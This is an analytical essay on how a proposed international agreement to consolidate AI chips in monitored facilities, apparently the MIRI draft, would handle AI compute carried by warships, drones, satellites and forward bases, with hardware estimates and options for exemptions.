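# Deployed and mobile military AI compute under an agreement to consolidate chips in monitored facilities

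## Deployed military compute and the plan to gather AI chips in monitored sites

Deployed military compute is the stock of AI chips that armed forces operate on ships, aircraft, vehicles and satellites, or at temporary bases, rather than in fixed data centers. AI chips are processors designed to do the arithmetic of modern AI very fast. Researchers have proposed international agreements to slow or stop the development of the most powerful AI systems. The most detailed proposal would move nearly all of these chips into declared facilities, which states report to an international body and open to inspectors. That rule is workable for data centers but not for warships, whose computers travel with them.

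The British aircraft carrier HMS Prince of Wales shows the difficulty. It left harbor in April 2025 for exercises and operations in the Mediterranean, the Middle East, South-east Asia, Japan and Australia (Royal Navy, 2025), and returned to Portsmouth eight months later, at the end of November (Royal Navy, 2026). For that deployment, the navy installed Saga, an AI system made by the British company Whitespace that helps the crew review mission data, record lessons and make decisions. Oracle (2026), which supplied the hardware, describes it as a dense portable server in a ruggedized case, built to work without a network connection. Oracle does not say how many AI chips it contains, and that number would matter a good deal under the proposed rules.

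Other forces want similar things. The US Navy tested AI-powered sonar for finding submarines during the multinational Rim of the Pacific exercise (Peck 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*). The US Marines are looking at ways to keep AI tools working when they lose their connection to the cloud (Tucker 2026, *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running*). In an essay for *Future Tech*, the technology pages of the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), John Babick lists questions that a destroyer's second-in-command should ask about onboard AI, starting with "Will it work when the satellite link drops?" If a navy wants a ship to run a language model that reads reports and a recognition model that sorts sonar or camera images, and to keep both working when the link is cut, the ship has to carry the chips.

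Not all military AI hardware raises this problem. In July 2026, a US Navy base in Monterey, California, received an NVIDIA DGX GB300, described in *Military's largest supercomputer is now live at Navy base* (Seck, 2026). That computer is sensitive, but it stays in one place, and a state could declare it like any other.

### Training, inference and their units

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a sentence or a sonar trace, into an output. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures the error, adjusts the parameters to reduce it, and repeats. Inference is running the finished model.

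Both consist mostly of multiplications and additions. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. For language models, researchers use a rule of thumb: training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and inference takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. So training a model of 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes

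6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

The same model uses about 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP to write a 1,000-word answer (about 1,300 tokens). One training run therefore takes as much computation as roughly two billion such answers. Because of this gap, an agreement might be able to stop large-scale training while leaving ordinary use alone.

FLOP measure an amount of work. The speed of a chip is a rate, in FLOP per second, and the usual yardstick is NVIDIA's H100, which performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. One H100-equivalent is that much computing rate, whatever chips supply it, and a newer chip may count as two or more. At the H100's full rate, a single chip needs about 117 days to perform 10^22 FLOP. A data center with 100,000 of them needs less than two minutes. (Real training runs get perhaps half of a chip's rated speed, but they can also use 8-bit numbers, which the H100 handles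 twice as fast, so the estimate roughly holds.)

The models a ship can run depend mostly on its accelerator memory, while speed determines how quickly they answer. Accelerator memory is the fast memory attached directly to an AI chip, and it holds the model's parameters while the chip works. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it. At two bytes for each 16-bit parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters fills 140 gigabytes, so it takes two H100s to hold it. Training the same model takes several times more memory because the computer must also store the corrections it is making to the parameters.

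### Why proposals regulate chips, and why they gather them

The draft agreement described below limits the amount of computation as a stand-in for what AI systems can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Computation needs hardware, and hardware is easier to control than software, which anyone can copy. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language account of the draft, describes the bottlenecks in supply: NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

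The chips have to be moved because, for now, inspectors need to know where each one is and be able to get to it. The drafters considered leaving each chip in place and having it report its own location and activity, but they judged that the security features on current chips would not hold against a determined state. Better features might take two to five years to develop.

The drafters think that sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their footprint and power draw, and that intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Small, scattered sets of chips, like those a navy carries to sea, are therefore the hardest for outsiders to find, which is a reason to bring them together.

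Consolidation is also meant to reduce the risk of breakout, in which a state exceeds the agreement's limits, openly or in secret, and reaches a banned capability before others can respond. Chips in a few known places are easier to monitor and, if necessary, to disable. This is a reason to consolidate the chips in commercial data centers, but it gives militaries a reason to resist consolidating theirs. Few admirals would want the chips that process a ship's sonar data kept where a rival could most easily disable them, and I expect this objection to remain even if the inspection problem has a technical fix.

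### The MIRI draft

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The team published it in November 2025 and has revised it since. A conference version by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, appeared in July 2026. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

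The agreement has fifteen articles. It would start between the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Other states would join later. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of tracking chips, checking their use and updating the technical definitions. Most of the provisions relevant to deployed hardware are in Articles II (definitions), IV (training), V (consolidation of chips) and VII (verification of their use).

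Article IV sets two main thresholds. A state must report any training run above 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) in advance and hand over the code and data for review, and both American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run before it starts. Training above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) is illegal. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. These limits are low by present standards. MIRI notes that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the Strict Threshold. The 10-billion-parameter model in the example above would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train, so it would need the inspectors' approval.

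Under the draft agreement, states may train models without reporting anything if they use less than 10^22 FLOP. This matters for ships because they will train models as well as run them. The US Navy is fitting its ships with a Data Edge Collection Kit. FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026) reports a speech in which Navy secretary John Phelan said crews will use the data they gather at sea to retrain AI models during operations. The draft counts any such retraining as a training run, but retraining a 10-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the threshold. The training rules would therefore allow this work without reporting, but the rules on where chips may be located would cause problems.

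Those rules depend on the definition of a covered chip cluster. A set of AI chips is covered if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in either computing rate (15,824 trillion 16-bit operations a second) or accelerator memory (1,280 gigabytes). Running at full rate, 16 H100s would reach the Monitored Threshold in about a week and the Strict Threshold in two years. To compare chips that use different number formats, the definition multiplies the rate of operations by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, and it scores practically the same when it does twice as many 8-bit operations, so a state can't lower a chip's score by quoting its rate in the slower format.

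Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same physical place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if a network joins them to perform work together. The drafters' examples of covered clusters include three servers of eight H100s each in one building, and NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack one generation older than the Monterey machine.

Article V requires each state to find all its covered clusters within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and place them in declared facilities. The state does not have to take ownership of them, and large data centers can stay where they are under monitoring. Smaller clusters would probably have to move, and their owners would use them remotely. The drafters do not consider this a great burden because so many firms already rent computing power in the cloud. Sets of chips at or below the limit may stay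 outside declared facilities, as long as nobody combines them into a larger cluster, rotates them among sites to evade monitoring, or uses them for banned training.

### Where a ship would fall foul of it

A ship with one portable server may comply with the agreement. If the server on HMS Prince of Wales held eight H100s and there were no other AI chips aboard, the carrier would be at half the limit, and Article V would allow it to sail. Two such servers would reach the limit exactly, and a third would exceed it, because a ship presumably counts as a single location, as a building does.

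The network test could cover smaller sets of chips. Suppose five ships in a task group, spread over several miles of sea, each carry four H100-equivalents and share one AI workload by radio. No ship is near the limit, and the radio link is far slower than 25 gigabits a second. But the group holds 20 H100-equivalents that "perform workloads together", so on a literal reading they are a covered cluster. The systems that the Marines are considering might raise the same question. Ditto, the software supplier in Tucker's report, proposes to connect devices over "whatever transports the customer brings". A drafter would need to settle whether sharing data among devices amounts to sharing a workload.

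The head of the Technical Body can immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered if delay would create a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it for longer. The drafters mention that the limit might have to drop to 8 H100-equivalents. If the limit dropped during a deployment, a ship that complied when it sailed could be in violation, with no declared facility within reach.

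Once a ship's chips do count as a covered cluster, it would struggle with nearly every duty that follows.

| Duty in Article V or VII | What happens on a warship |
|---|---|
| A register gives the location of each cluster, and the state updates it at least every 90 days | The entry is wrong as soon as the ship sails; an eight-month deployment spans at least two updates |
| Inspectors have physical access, for instance within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights | At 15 knots the ship moves 180 nautical miles in 12 hours |
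| The state gives 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of chips and waits for approval | In 14 days the same ship can cover about 5,000 nautical miles |
| The state keeps its AI chips in few enough places for inspectors to monitor | Each ship, aircraft or forward base adds another place |
| The Technical Body verifies chip use continuously on site, and the operator switches off chips it cannot verify | The navy accepts foreign monitoring aboard during operations or loses the use of its AI |
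| Nobody destroys chips without oversight | A crew about to lose its ship cannot wait for a witness |

Some of these conflicts are less serious than they appear. The 12 hours is only an example of what access "may include", so negotiators could choose another figure for ships, although no figure would help with a satellite. The ban on rotating chips applies only to small, uncovered sets, and only when the purpose is to defeat monitoring. A navy that moves a portable server from a ship in refit to one about to sail has an innocent reason. But an observer would see the same movement whether the reason was innocent or not, and the draft offers no way to tell the difference.

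The transfer clause is harder to interpret, and I think it is the clause most in need of repair. The draft does not define "transfer". If the word means a change of owner or custodian, a ship can sail with its chips without making a transfer. If it means a change of location, each departure needs two weeks' notice and the approval of a body answerable to a rival power. The clause also covers "any planned transfer of AI chips", not only chips in covered clusters, so on the second reading even a ship with a single small server would have to report its movements. Emergency transfers made for "safety or security reasons" need only a report as soon as practicable. A government could stretch that exception to cover most naval deployments, and if its rivals did the same, the rule would have little effect.

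No clause in the draft deals with deployed military hardware. The draft mentions ships, aircraft, vehicles and satellites only as means of observation or transport, or as examples from older treaties, never as places that might hold AI chips. The nearest provision, in Article VII, allows the Technical Body to verify sensitive sites by less intrusive methods, and the accompanying notes mention militaries that may not want monitoring of their data centers. This eases the inspection of a fixed site like Monterey, but the chips must still be kept at a site. Article IV also lets the Technical Body make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles, but these are exceptions to the limits on training and do not allow a ship to keep chips outside a monitored facility.

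The gap is probably not a deliberate refusal, since the drafters call their numbers guesses and leave many details to annexes that negotiators would write later. Inspectors and individual states similarly worked out the details of nuclear safeguards outside the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But under the current text, a state that sent a covered cluster to sea would be in breach.

### Other proposals, and the state of play

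The importance of deployed military compute depends on the limits an agreement sets. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed much higher limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one. The limit for running a model equals the output of about 100,000 H100s. No ship has close to that much computing power, so these limits would require no exemption for deployed hardware. Haydn Belfield's 2025 paper on four institutions for governing advanced AI also relies on regulating large-scale computing, with usage reports from data centers. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) examines how states could check one another's compliance and is not a draft treaty.

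MIRI's draft runs into the problem because its limit is so low. The drafters set it low because they fear that better training methods will let developers do more with fewer chips. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. Anyone who shares that fear has to write an exception for warships and can't simply raise the limit enough to allow their chips.

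No government is bound by any of these proposals or anything like them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. MIRI sketches a path to adoption in which the United States and China would first track AI hardware at home, then tell each other about the hardware behind their most consequential systems, and then negotiate binding limits. On this path, a navy would have to count the chips on its ships well before anyone asked it to move them to shore.

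## Listing what forces carry into the field and which uses need it there

A negotiator writing a rule for deployed AI chips would first need to know how many there are, how powerful they are and what armed forces use them for. Manufacturers publish specifications, Ukraine takes Russian weapons apart and publishes what it finds, and armed forces describe some of their exercises. These sources support a rough inventory that is fairly good for drones, patchy for ships and bases, and nearly empty for submarines and most Chinese forces.

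### Converting data sheets into H100-equivalents

Makers of small AI chips usually advertise trillions of 8-bit operations a second. Under the MIRI draft's definition, multiplying that figure by eight gives the chip's score, and dividing the score by 15,824 (the H100's score) gives H100-equivalents. The advertised figure is often twice what it should be for this calculation. Recent NVIDIA chips run twice as fast when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a fixed pattern (known as sparsity), and the company tends to quote the faster rate. The H100's score is based on its rate without sparsity, 989 trillion operations a second, so other chips' scores should be calculated the same way. NVIDIA lists the Jetson Orin NX 16GB, a computer module for robots and drones, at 100 trillion operations a second with sparsity and 50 trillion without. The lower figure makes it 0.025 H100-equivalents.

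Some small chips' scores also depend on the number format, though an H100 scores the same in 16-bit and 8-bit work. The older Jetson Xavier NX performs 6 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 21 trillion 8-bit ones, according to *Auterion Launches NVIDIA Jetson Xavier NX-Powered AI Node*, so its score is either 96 or 168. A rule should use a chip's highest score, since a state trying to hide computing power would report the lowest.

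### Drones and missiles

In July 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Skyfall and the Swiss-American company Auterion began delivering 50,000 Shrike attack drones to Ukraine's forces, according to *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026). Each carries a Skynode S, a computer about the size of a matchbox. The pilot picks a target through the drone's camera, and the drone then follows it and flies into it without further commands, even if jamming has cut the radio link and satellite navigation. Auterion rates the AI processor at 2.3 trillion operations a second, with 4 gigabytes of memory and a power draw of 4 to 6 watts. If those are 8-bit operations, one drone has about 0.001 H100-equivalents, and all 50,000 together have about 58.

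Their memory adds up much faster. The 50,000 drones hold 200,000 gigabytes, as much as 2,500 H100s. A depot with 320 Shrikes would reach the MIRI draft's memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. They would count only if negotiators treated a drone's processor as an AI chip and its ordinary memory as accelerator memory. That reading would have the odd result that a warehouse of small drones had to become a declared facility but a warship with eight H100s did not.

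Russia uses somewhat larger chips, which it gets from abroad. *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (Levytska, 2026) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence service found an NVIDIA Jetson Orin module in the S-71 Monochrome, a new cruise missile. The service said only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. It was more definite about the V2U, a strike drone that Russian forces have flown on the Sumy front. According to *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025), the V2U finds and selects targets on its own, using a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin. The most powerful Orin module has 64 gigabytes of memory, draws up to 60 watts and equals about 0.07 H100-equivalents.

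Developers use these small chips partly by choice. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets so that they run on cheap onboard chips, which also lets the firms update the models quickly. NVIDIA has sold Orin NX modules in bulk for $400 to $600 each. If Ukraine and its partners have not managed to keep such parts out of Russian missiles, an international body is unlikely to collect them successfully.

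The next generation will be more powerful. NVIDIA rates the Jetson Thor, its most powerful robot computer, at 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations a second with the sparsity bonus, or 0.26 H100-equivalents. It has 128 gigabytes of memory, more than an H100, but the memory is slower. Ten in one place would reach the MIRI draft's memory limit with a combined computing rate of less than three H100-equivalents.

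### Aircraft, vehicles, ships and bases

Larger platforms can carry data center chips in rugged cases. In June 2026, Systel (2026), an American maker of military computers, launched the Warhorse, a server for land vehicles, aircraft and ships with an NVIDIA Blackwell graphics processor. Systel does not name the exact chip in its description. If it is the RTX PRO 6000 server edition, which has 96 gigabytes of memory according to NVIDIA, one Warhorse is about half an H100-equivalent. The server can also hold two terabytes of memory, but most of that serves its ordinary processors, so it should not count as accelerator memory.

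The Warhorse shows what an aircraft or vehicle can carry, though not how many do. For China, even what they can carry is hard to establish. Reuters reported in 2025 that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a self-driving military vehicle that used the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI. The report does not establish which chips the vehicle carries or whether the model runs on board.

Warships have the space and power for much more. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts at full load, before cooling. An aircraft carrier could easily supply that, while most armored vehicles would struggle to power and cool the chips. The contents of the portable server on HMS Prince of Wales are not public. In April, The Washington Times (2026) described a containerized data center that the American company Armada has put aboard a US warship, but its chip count is not public either. Submarines probably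 need onboard analysis more than any other vessel, since they depend on sonar and seldom transmit, but their hardware is the least documented.

Forward bases are easier to study because exercises produce publicity. In July 2025, the US Air Force took a transportable Google server to Guam for the exercise Mobility Guardian and ran it with no outside connection. *Google Distributed Cloud at the edge powers U.S. Air Force Mobility Guardian* (Najmi and Kobuke, 2025) reports that the server transcribed and translated speech, read text in images, summarized documents, tracked aircraft from air defense data, answered questions about maintenance manuals and gave engineers a place to write software. Najmi and Kobuke mention its graphics processors but not their model or number.

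Command-post hardware may be shrinking. In May 2026 the American company Legion Intelligence showed Centurion III, which Military Embedded Systems' *Legion Intelligence unveils agentic AI platform and laptop-class edge system* (2026) describes as roughly laptop-sized. If staff officers can do useful work with a machine that small, a command post may need far less than 16 H100-equivalents.

### Chips in orbit

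Military satellites could use AI to pick out the images worth sending to the ground, but so far most orbital hardware with published specifications is commercial. The American startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 in November 2025 and raised $250 million in August 2026 (Deutscher 2026, *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit*). Google has said it will launch two test satellites carrying its own AI chips by early 2027.

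In May 2025, the Chinese company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched twelve satellites, the first of a planned 2,800 in their Three-Body Computing Constellation. They reported up to 744 trillion operations a second per satellite and 5,000 trillion for all twelve. If those are 8-bit operations, the twelve provide about 2.5 H100-equivalents. Laser links between the satellites carry up to 100 gigabits a second, four times the speed at which the MIRI draft treats separate machines as one cluster. Even as one cluster, the first twelve would be far below the limit. The full constellation is planned to reach a million trillion operations a second, which would make it a single cluster of about 500 H100-equivalents.

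SpaceX has the largest plan for orbital computing. On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission licensed up to a million data center satellites for SpaceX's Starmind constellation, and the company has until November 2033 to launch the first. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX's goal of adding 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year would take thousands of launches a year, but regulators have approved or cleared about 145 a year for its Starship rocket. Canales also cites four cost models in which orbital computing costs about 1.5 to more than 3 times as much as computing on the ground. Canales once worked for Viasat, a competitor that opposed the license, but the figure of thousands of launches comes from SpaceX's own filing.

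Even a pilot fleet of AI satellites could matter for the rules. On December 1, NVIDIA announced Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin data center hardware redesigned with SpaceX for use in space (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). SpaceX will build it into Starmind satellites, and other AI spacecraft may use it too (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). On the ground, one Rubin chip performs about 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second in training, or roughly nine H100-equivalents. If the space version is as fast, a satellite with two of these chips would exceed the MIRI limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and inspectors could not visit it.

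Any military role for these constellations is mostly inferred. *Pentagon classified AI push expected to drive demand for rugged embedded computing*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that SpaceX is one of eight companies with Pentagon agreements to put AI on classified networks, but it does not mention orbital data centers. A drafter should still distinguish two kinds of satellite. An imaging satellite that sorts its own pictures is a deployed platform, like a ship. An orbital data center that answers questions from the ground is a remote data center, and armed forces that use it are already relying on a distant facility, so the military need for local chips is no reason to exempt it.

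The table lists the systems with at least some public documentation. Where the exact chip is uncertain, it gives the figures for the most likely or largest version.

| Class | System | AI chip | Power | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drone, Ukraine | Shrike with Skynode S | Small built-in AI processor | 4–6 W | 4 GB | 0.001 |
| Attack drone, Russia | V2U | Jetson Orin | Up to 60 W | Up to 64 GB | Up to 0.07 |
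| Cruise missile, Russia | S-71 Monochrome | Jetson Orin | Up to 60 W | Up to 64 GB | Up to 0.07 |
| Aircraft, vehicle or ship, US | Systel Warhorse (on sale) | Blackwell, probably RTX PRO 6000 | Up to 600 W | 96 GB | 0.5 |
| Vehicle, China | Norinco self-driving vehicle | No figure | No figure | No figure | Unknown |
| Aircraft carrier, UK | Saga on HMS Prince of Wales | No figure | No figure | No figure | Unknown |
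| Forward base, US | Google server in Guam | Unnamed graphics processors | No figure | No figure | Unknown |
| Satellite, US company | Starcloud's first satellite | One H100 | Up to 700 W | 80 GB | 1 |
| Satellite, Chinese company and institute | Three-Body, each satellite | No figure | No figure | No figure | Up to 0.4 |

No single military unit with a known figure in the table comes near 16 H100-equivalents. The figures are missing for the Chinese vehicle, the British carrier and the base in Guam. The gaps for ships and bases matter most, because those units have enough space and power to exceed the limit.

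### Delay, jamming, silence and bandwidth

Armed forces give several reasons for carrying chips with them, some better than others. The most common is speed. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March 2026, calls latency (the time data takes to travel) the main obstacle to using AI in highly time-sensitive operations.

A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 kilometers through optical fiber and back. If the question and the answer both go through a satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometers up, the trip takes about half a second. In that time, a drone flying at 30 meters a second covers 15 meters and a cruise missile flying at 250 meters a second covers 125 meters, so either could miss its target. But half a second makes no difference to a staff officer who waits ten seconds for a language model to write a summary.

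Some of the evidence that military users need fast results does not show that they need chips in the field. The Washington Times quotes Tyler Sweatt, an Army veteran who now runs a military software company, on ground sensors that his outpost in Afghanistan received in 2006. The warning that people were approaching arrived about a day and a half after the gunfight. Data crosses the world much faster than that, so most of the delay must have come from the people and systems that handled the data, and a faster process in the United States could have removed it. Similarly, Legion Intelligence's summary of its case study credits a disconnected Centurion system with cutting intelligence work from hours to minutes in a US exercise. That may well be true, but the summary does not compare the system with the same software running in a distant data center.

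Jamming is a stronger reason than delay to keep computing in the field. Human pilots fly attack drones over radio links and take about a fifth of a second to react, so a short delay need not make an attack fail, but a broken link usually does. The makers of the Shrike had the drone control the last part of its flight itself because electronic warfare often cuts the link there, which better remote data centers would not prevent. The same applies to navigation after satellite signals fail, and to the computers that control jamming and the defense against it.

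A force that keeps radio silence has a similar problem. A ship can reveal its position by transmitting, but not by receiving broadcasts. A silent ship can still receive analysis done elsewhere, such as a picture of shipping in the region, but it can't send its own sonar recordings to a data center for processing. A submerged submarine is more limited, because the radio frequencies that reach it carry at most a few hundred bits a second. In both cases, anything that depends on the vessel's own sensors has to run on board.

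The uses differ most clearly in how much bandwidth they need. A thousand words of text take up about 50,000 bits, which even a poor satellite link can carry in a few seconds. Video from a single drone may need 5 million bits a second, so a thousand drones would need 5 gigabits a second. A sonar array with 500 underwater microphones, each recording 10,000 16-bit samples a second, produces a continuous 80 million bits a second. It therefore makes sense to process video and sonar near the sensor and send only the results, but there is little to gain from doing this with text. This weakens the argument for large exemptions, because language models take up the most memory and need the least bandwidth.

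### The attacks on data centers in the Gulf

Until 2026, the argument that an enemy might destroy a military's data centers was mostly theoretical. On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense research institute RUSI. RUSI calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. The attacks interrupted banking, payments and other services (Kahn 2026).

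A later strike reportedly damaged an Amazon facility in Bahrain, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. Kamiar (2026), in *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, and that Bahrain, the United States and Amazon did not respond.

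The damage has lasted. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates, and that the attacks had effectively taken its Bahrain region offline. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Emirates are now considering underground data centers.

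Dan Wright, who runs Armada, told The Washington Times that armed forces should "stockpile AI in a box" at strategic places around the world, a conclusion that suits his company. The attacks do show that a few drones can shut down a large fixed site within range. They also strengthen the objection to putting military chips in declared facilities, because the register of those facilities would give a rival their locations, although the rival would probably know most of the large ones anyway.

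But the attacks are weak evidence that armed forces lost anything by relying on remote computing. Nobody has shown publicly that the damaged sites did any work for US forces. Just Security notes that the Pentagon requires cloud contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises unless an official approves an exception. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites held military workloads.

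AWS says most of the customers have been able to resume operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Ukraine did something similar early in Russia's full-scale invasion when it moved national data abroad, a step that CSIS's *What Are the Unintended Consequences of the U.S.-Iran Conflict* calls vital to its resilience. Russia did not attack data centers in neighboring NATO countries, but Iran did attack data centers in other countries, so a border is not enough protection by itself, and distance and spare copies matter more. The Strategist's *Cloud to ground* finds the systems that did not collapse more instructive than those that did.

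The case for dispersal therefore supports only a narrower requirement, that a force not depend on one data center or on several within range of the same enemy. A handful of monitored sites spread across its own territory could meet that requirement if each could take over from the others. The force does not need hundreds of unmonitored sites near the front for this purpose, although it still needs local chips for work that has to continue when the link fails.

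### The case for reach-back

The US military already does much of its AI work through reach-back, which means using a distant data center over a communications link. When service members use Anthropic's Claude, the model usually runs in a secure Amazon cloud and not on a plane or ship, according to an article from Georgia Tech. The article says the United States has used AI, Claude in particular, to support the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and the strikes on Iran. According to RUSI, Amazon also hosts the US military's Maven Smart System, and Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield management system on a public cloud. These examples make it hard to argue that all military AI has to travel with the troops.

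Staff work may also need fewer chips than one would expect from its number of users. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, in its first five months and sent tens of millions of prompts. If they sent 50 million prompts and a model with 100 billion parameters answered each in 1,000 words, the answers would have taken about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which a single H100 at its full rate could perform in five months. The real need was certainly higher, because chips answering questions run well below their rated speed, models also read long documents, and users have set up hundreds of thousands of AI agents. But even if this estimate is a hundred times too low, about a hundred H100s would have been enough on average, and a monitored data center could easily supply that.

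Remote sites can also run better models. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which is the memory of about 13 H100s. Few ships would have room under the limit for both that and their sensor work. A ship could carry a small model for ordinary questions and send the hard ones to shore whenever it has a link. Some answers would be worse during an outage, and the ship's commander would have to know in advance which tasks the small model does badly.

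Reach-back has other drawbacks that its supporters tend to overlook. Inspectors at a monitored site might see military use rise before an attack, even if they never saw any prompts. A data center that serves mainly military users would be a lawful target in war, and one that mixes military and civilian work puts civilian services at risk. Armed forces also depend on whoever runs the site. In 2025, according to Just Security, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to its cloud. A government could avoid depending on a company by running its own data centers, which could still be declared facilities.

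A negotiator could reasonably ask a navy to justify its onboard chips one use at a time. The uses that most clearly need local chips, such as drone guidance, run on very small ones. Most uses that need large chips can tolerate a delay or an occasional outage. The main exceptions are probably sensor work on ships and submarines and some processing on satellites, and the amount of hardware these require is not public. The list below sorts the uses roughly by how much a force would lose by moving them out of the field.

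Must be local:

- Guiding a drone or missile to its target when jamming may cut the link.
- Navigating without satellite signals.
- Detecting and stopping incoming missiles and drones, and controlling jammers, where a force has seconds or less to respond.
- Analyzing sonar and other sensor data on submarines and on ships that keep radio silence.

Better local:

- Sorting satellite images and drone video before transmission. Without it, a force needs far more bandwidth or has to discard data.
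- Tracking aircraft around a forward base, where an outage could leave the base without warning.
- Running a small language model for translation, manuals and reports on ships and bases that expect to lose contact.
- Retraining recognition models on sensor data gathered at sea. A ship with a good link could send selected recordings ashore, at the price of slower updates.

Can be remote:

- Combining intelligence from many sources. Most of the data comes from elsewhere anyway, and the cost is a pause during outages.
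- Planning operations, managing supplies and doing office work, with a small local model or human staff as a fallback.
- Writing and testing software, which can usually wait for a connection.
- Training new models from scratch, which no deployed unit needs to do.

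## Choosing the legal form of an exemption

Drafters who accept that some chips must travel with the forces that use them still have to decide how the rule on declared facilities should treat those chips. The agreement could take at least six approaches: grant no exemption, exempt everything military, exempt certain kinds of platform, exempt small sets of chips whoever owns them, release chips from monitoring temporarily when a state gives notice, or keep every chip under the rule but check military ones less closely. States have tried versions of several of these approaches with submarine fuel and tanks.

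### No exemption, or one for everything military

Without an exemption, every AI chip, however small, would have to be kept in a declared facility. If the definition of an AI chip included drone guidance computers, they would become illegal the day the agreement took effect. States whose forces use little AI might accept that, but the United States and China almost certainly would not, and the MIRI draft cannot take effect without both. The rule would cover every chip on paper, but forces would keep their chips and not report them. An inspector who found an undeclared module in a missile could not tell whether it was a dangerous violation or one that every army was committing.

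An exemption for everything military would be the easiest form for defense ministries to accept. It would also hide far more computing than the need for local chips justifies, including fixed machines like the Navy's supercomputer in Monterey. A government could abuse the exemption by relabeling civilian facilities as military, for example by leasing a commercial data center to its defense ministry to end inspections there.

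The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, already have something close to this for nuclear material. All other NPT members must accept safeguards, the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirms that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The five accept them only by voluntary offer. Laura Rockwood, who spent 28 years in the IAEA's legal office, explains in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017) that all five may withdraw material at their own discretion, that they offer very few facilities in practice, and that none of them has to report on its naval reactors.

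Other states could accept this partly because the five nuclear-weapon states already had the bomb, so inspecting them would not have prevented a first one. But nobody has built artificial superintelligence, so inspections could still help prevent it. Most advanced AI development takes place in the United States and China, and a blanket military exemption would leave unchecked the two states best placed to break the agreement.

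A state can quickly exploit a military label, as the Soviet Union did under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. In November 1990, 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the treaty, which limited tanks, armored combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. When the signatories exchanged data, the Soviet Union reported that it had transferred three motorized rifle divisions from the army to the navy's coastal defense forces. It argued that the limits did not apply to the weapons of these divisions or of its naval infantry, because the negotiating mandate had excluded naval forces.

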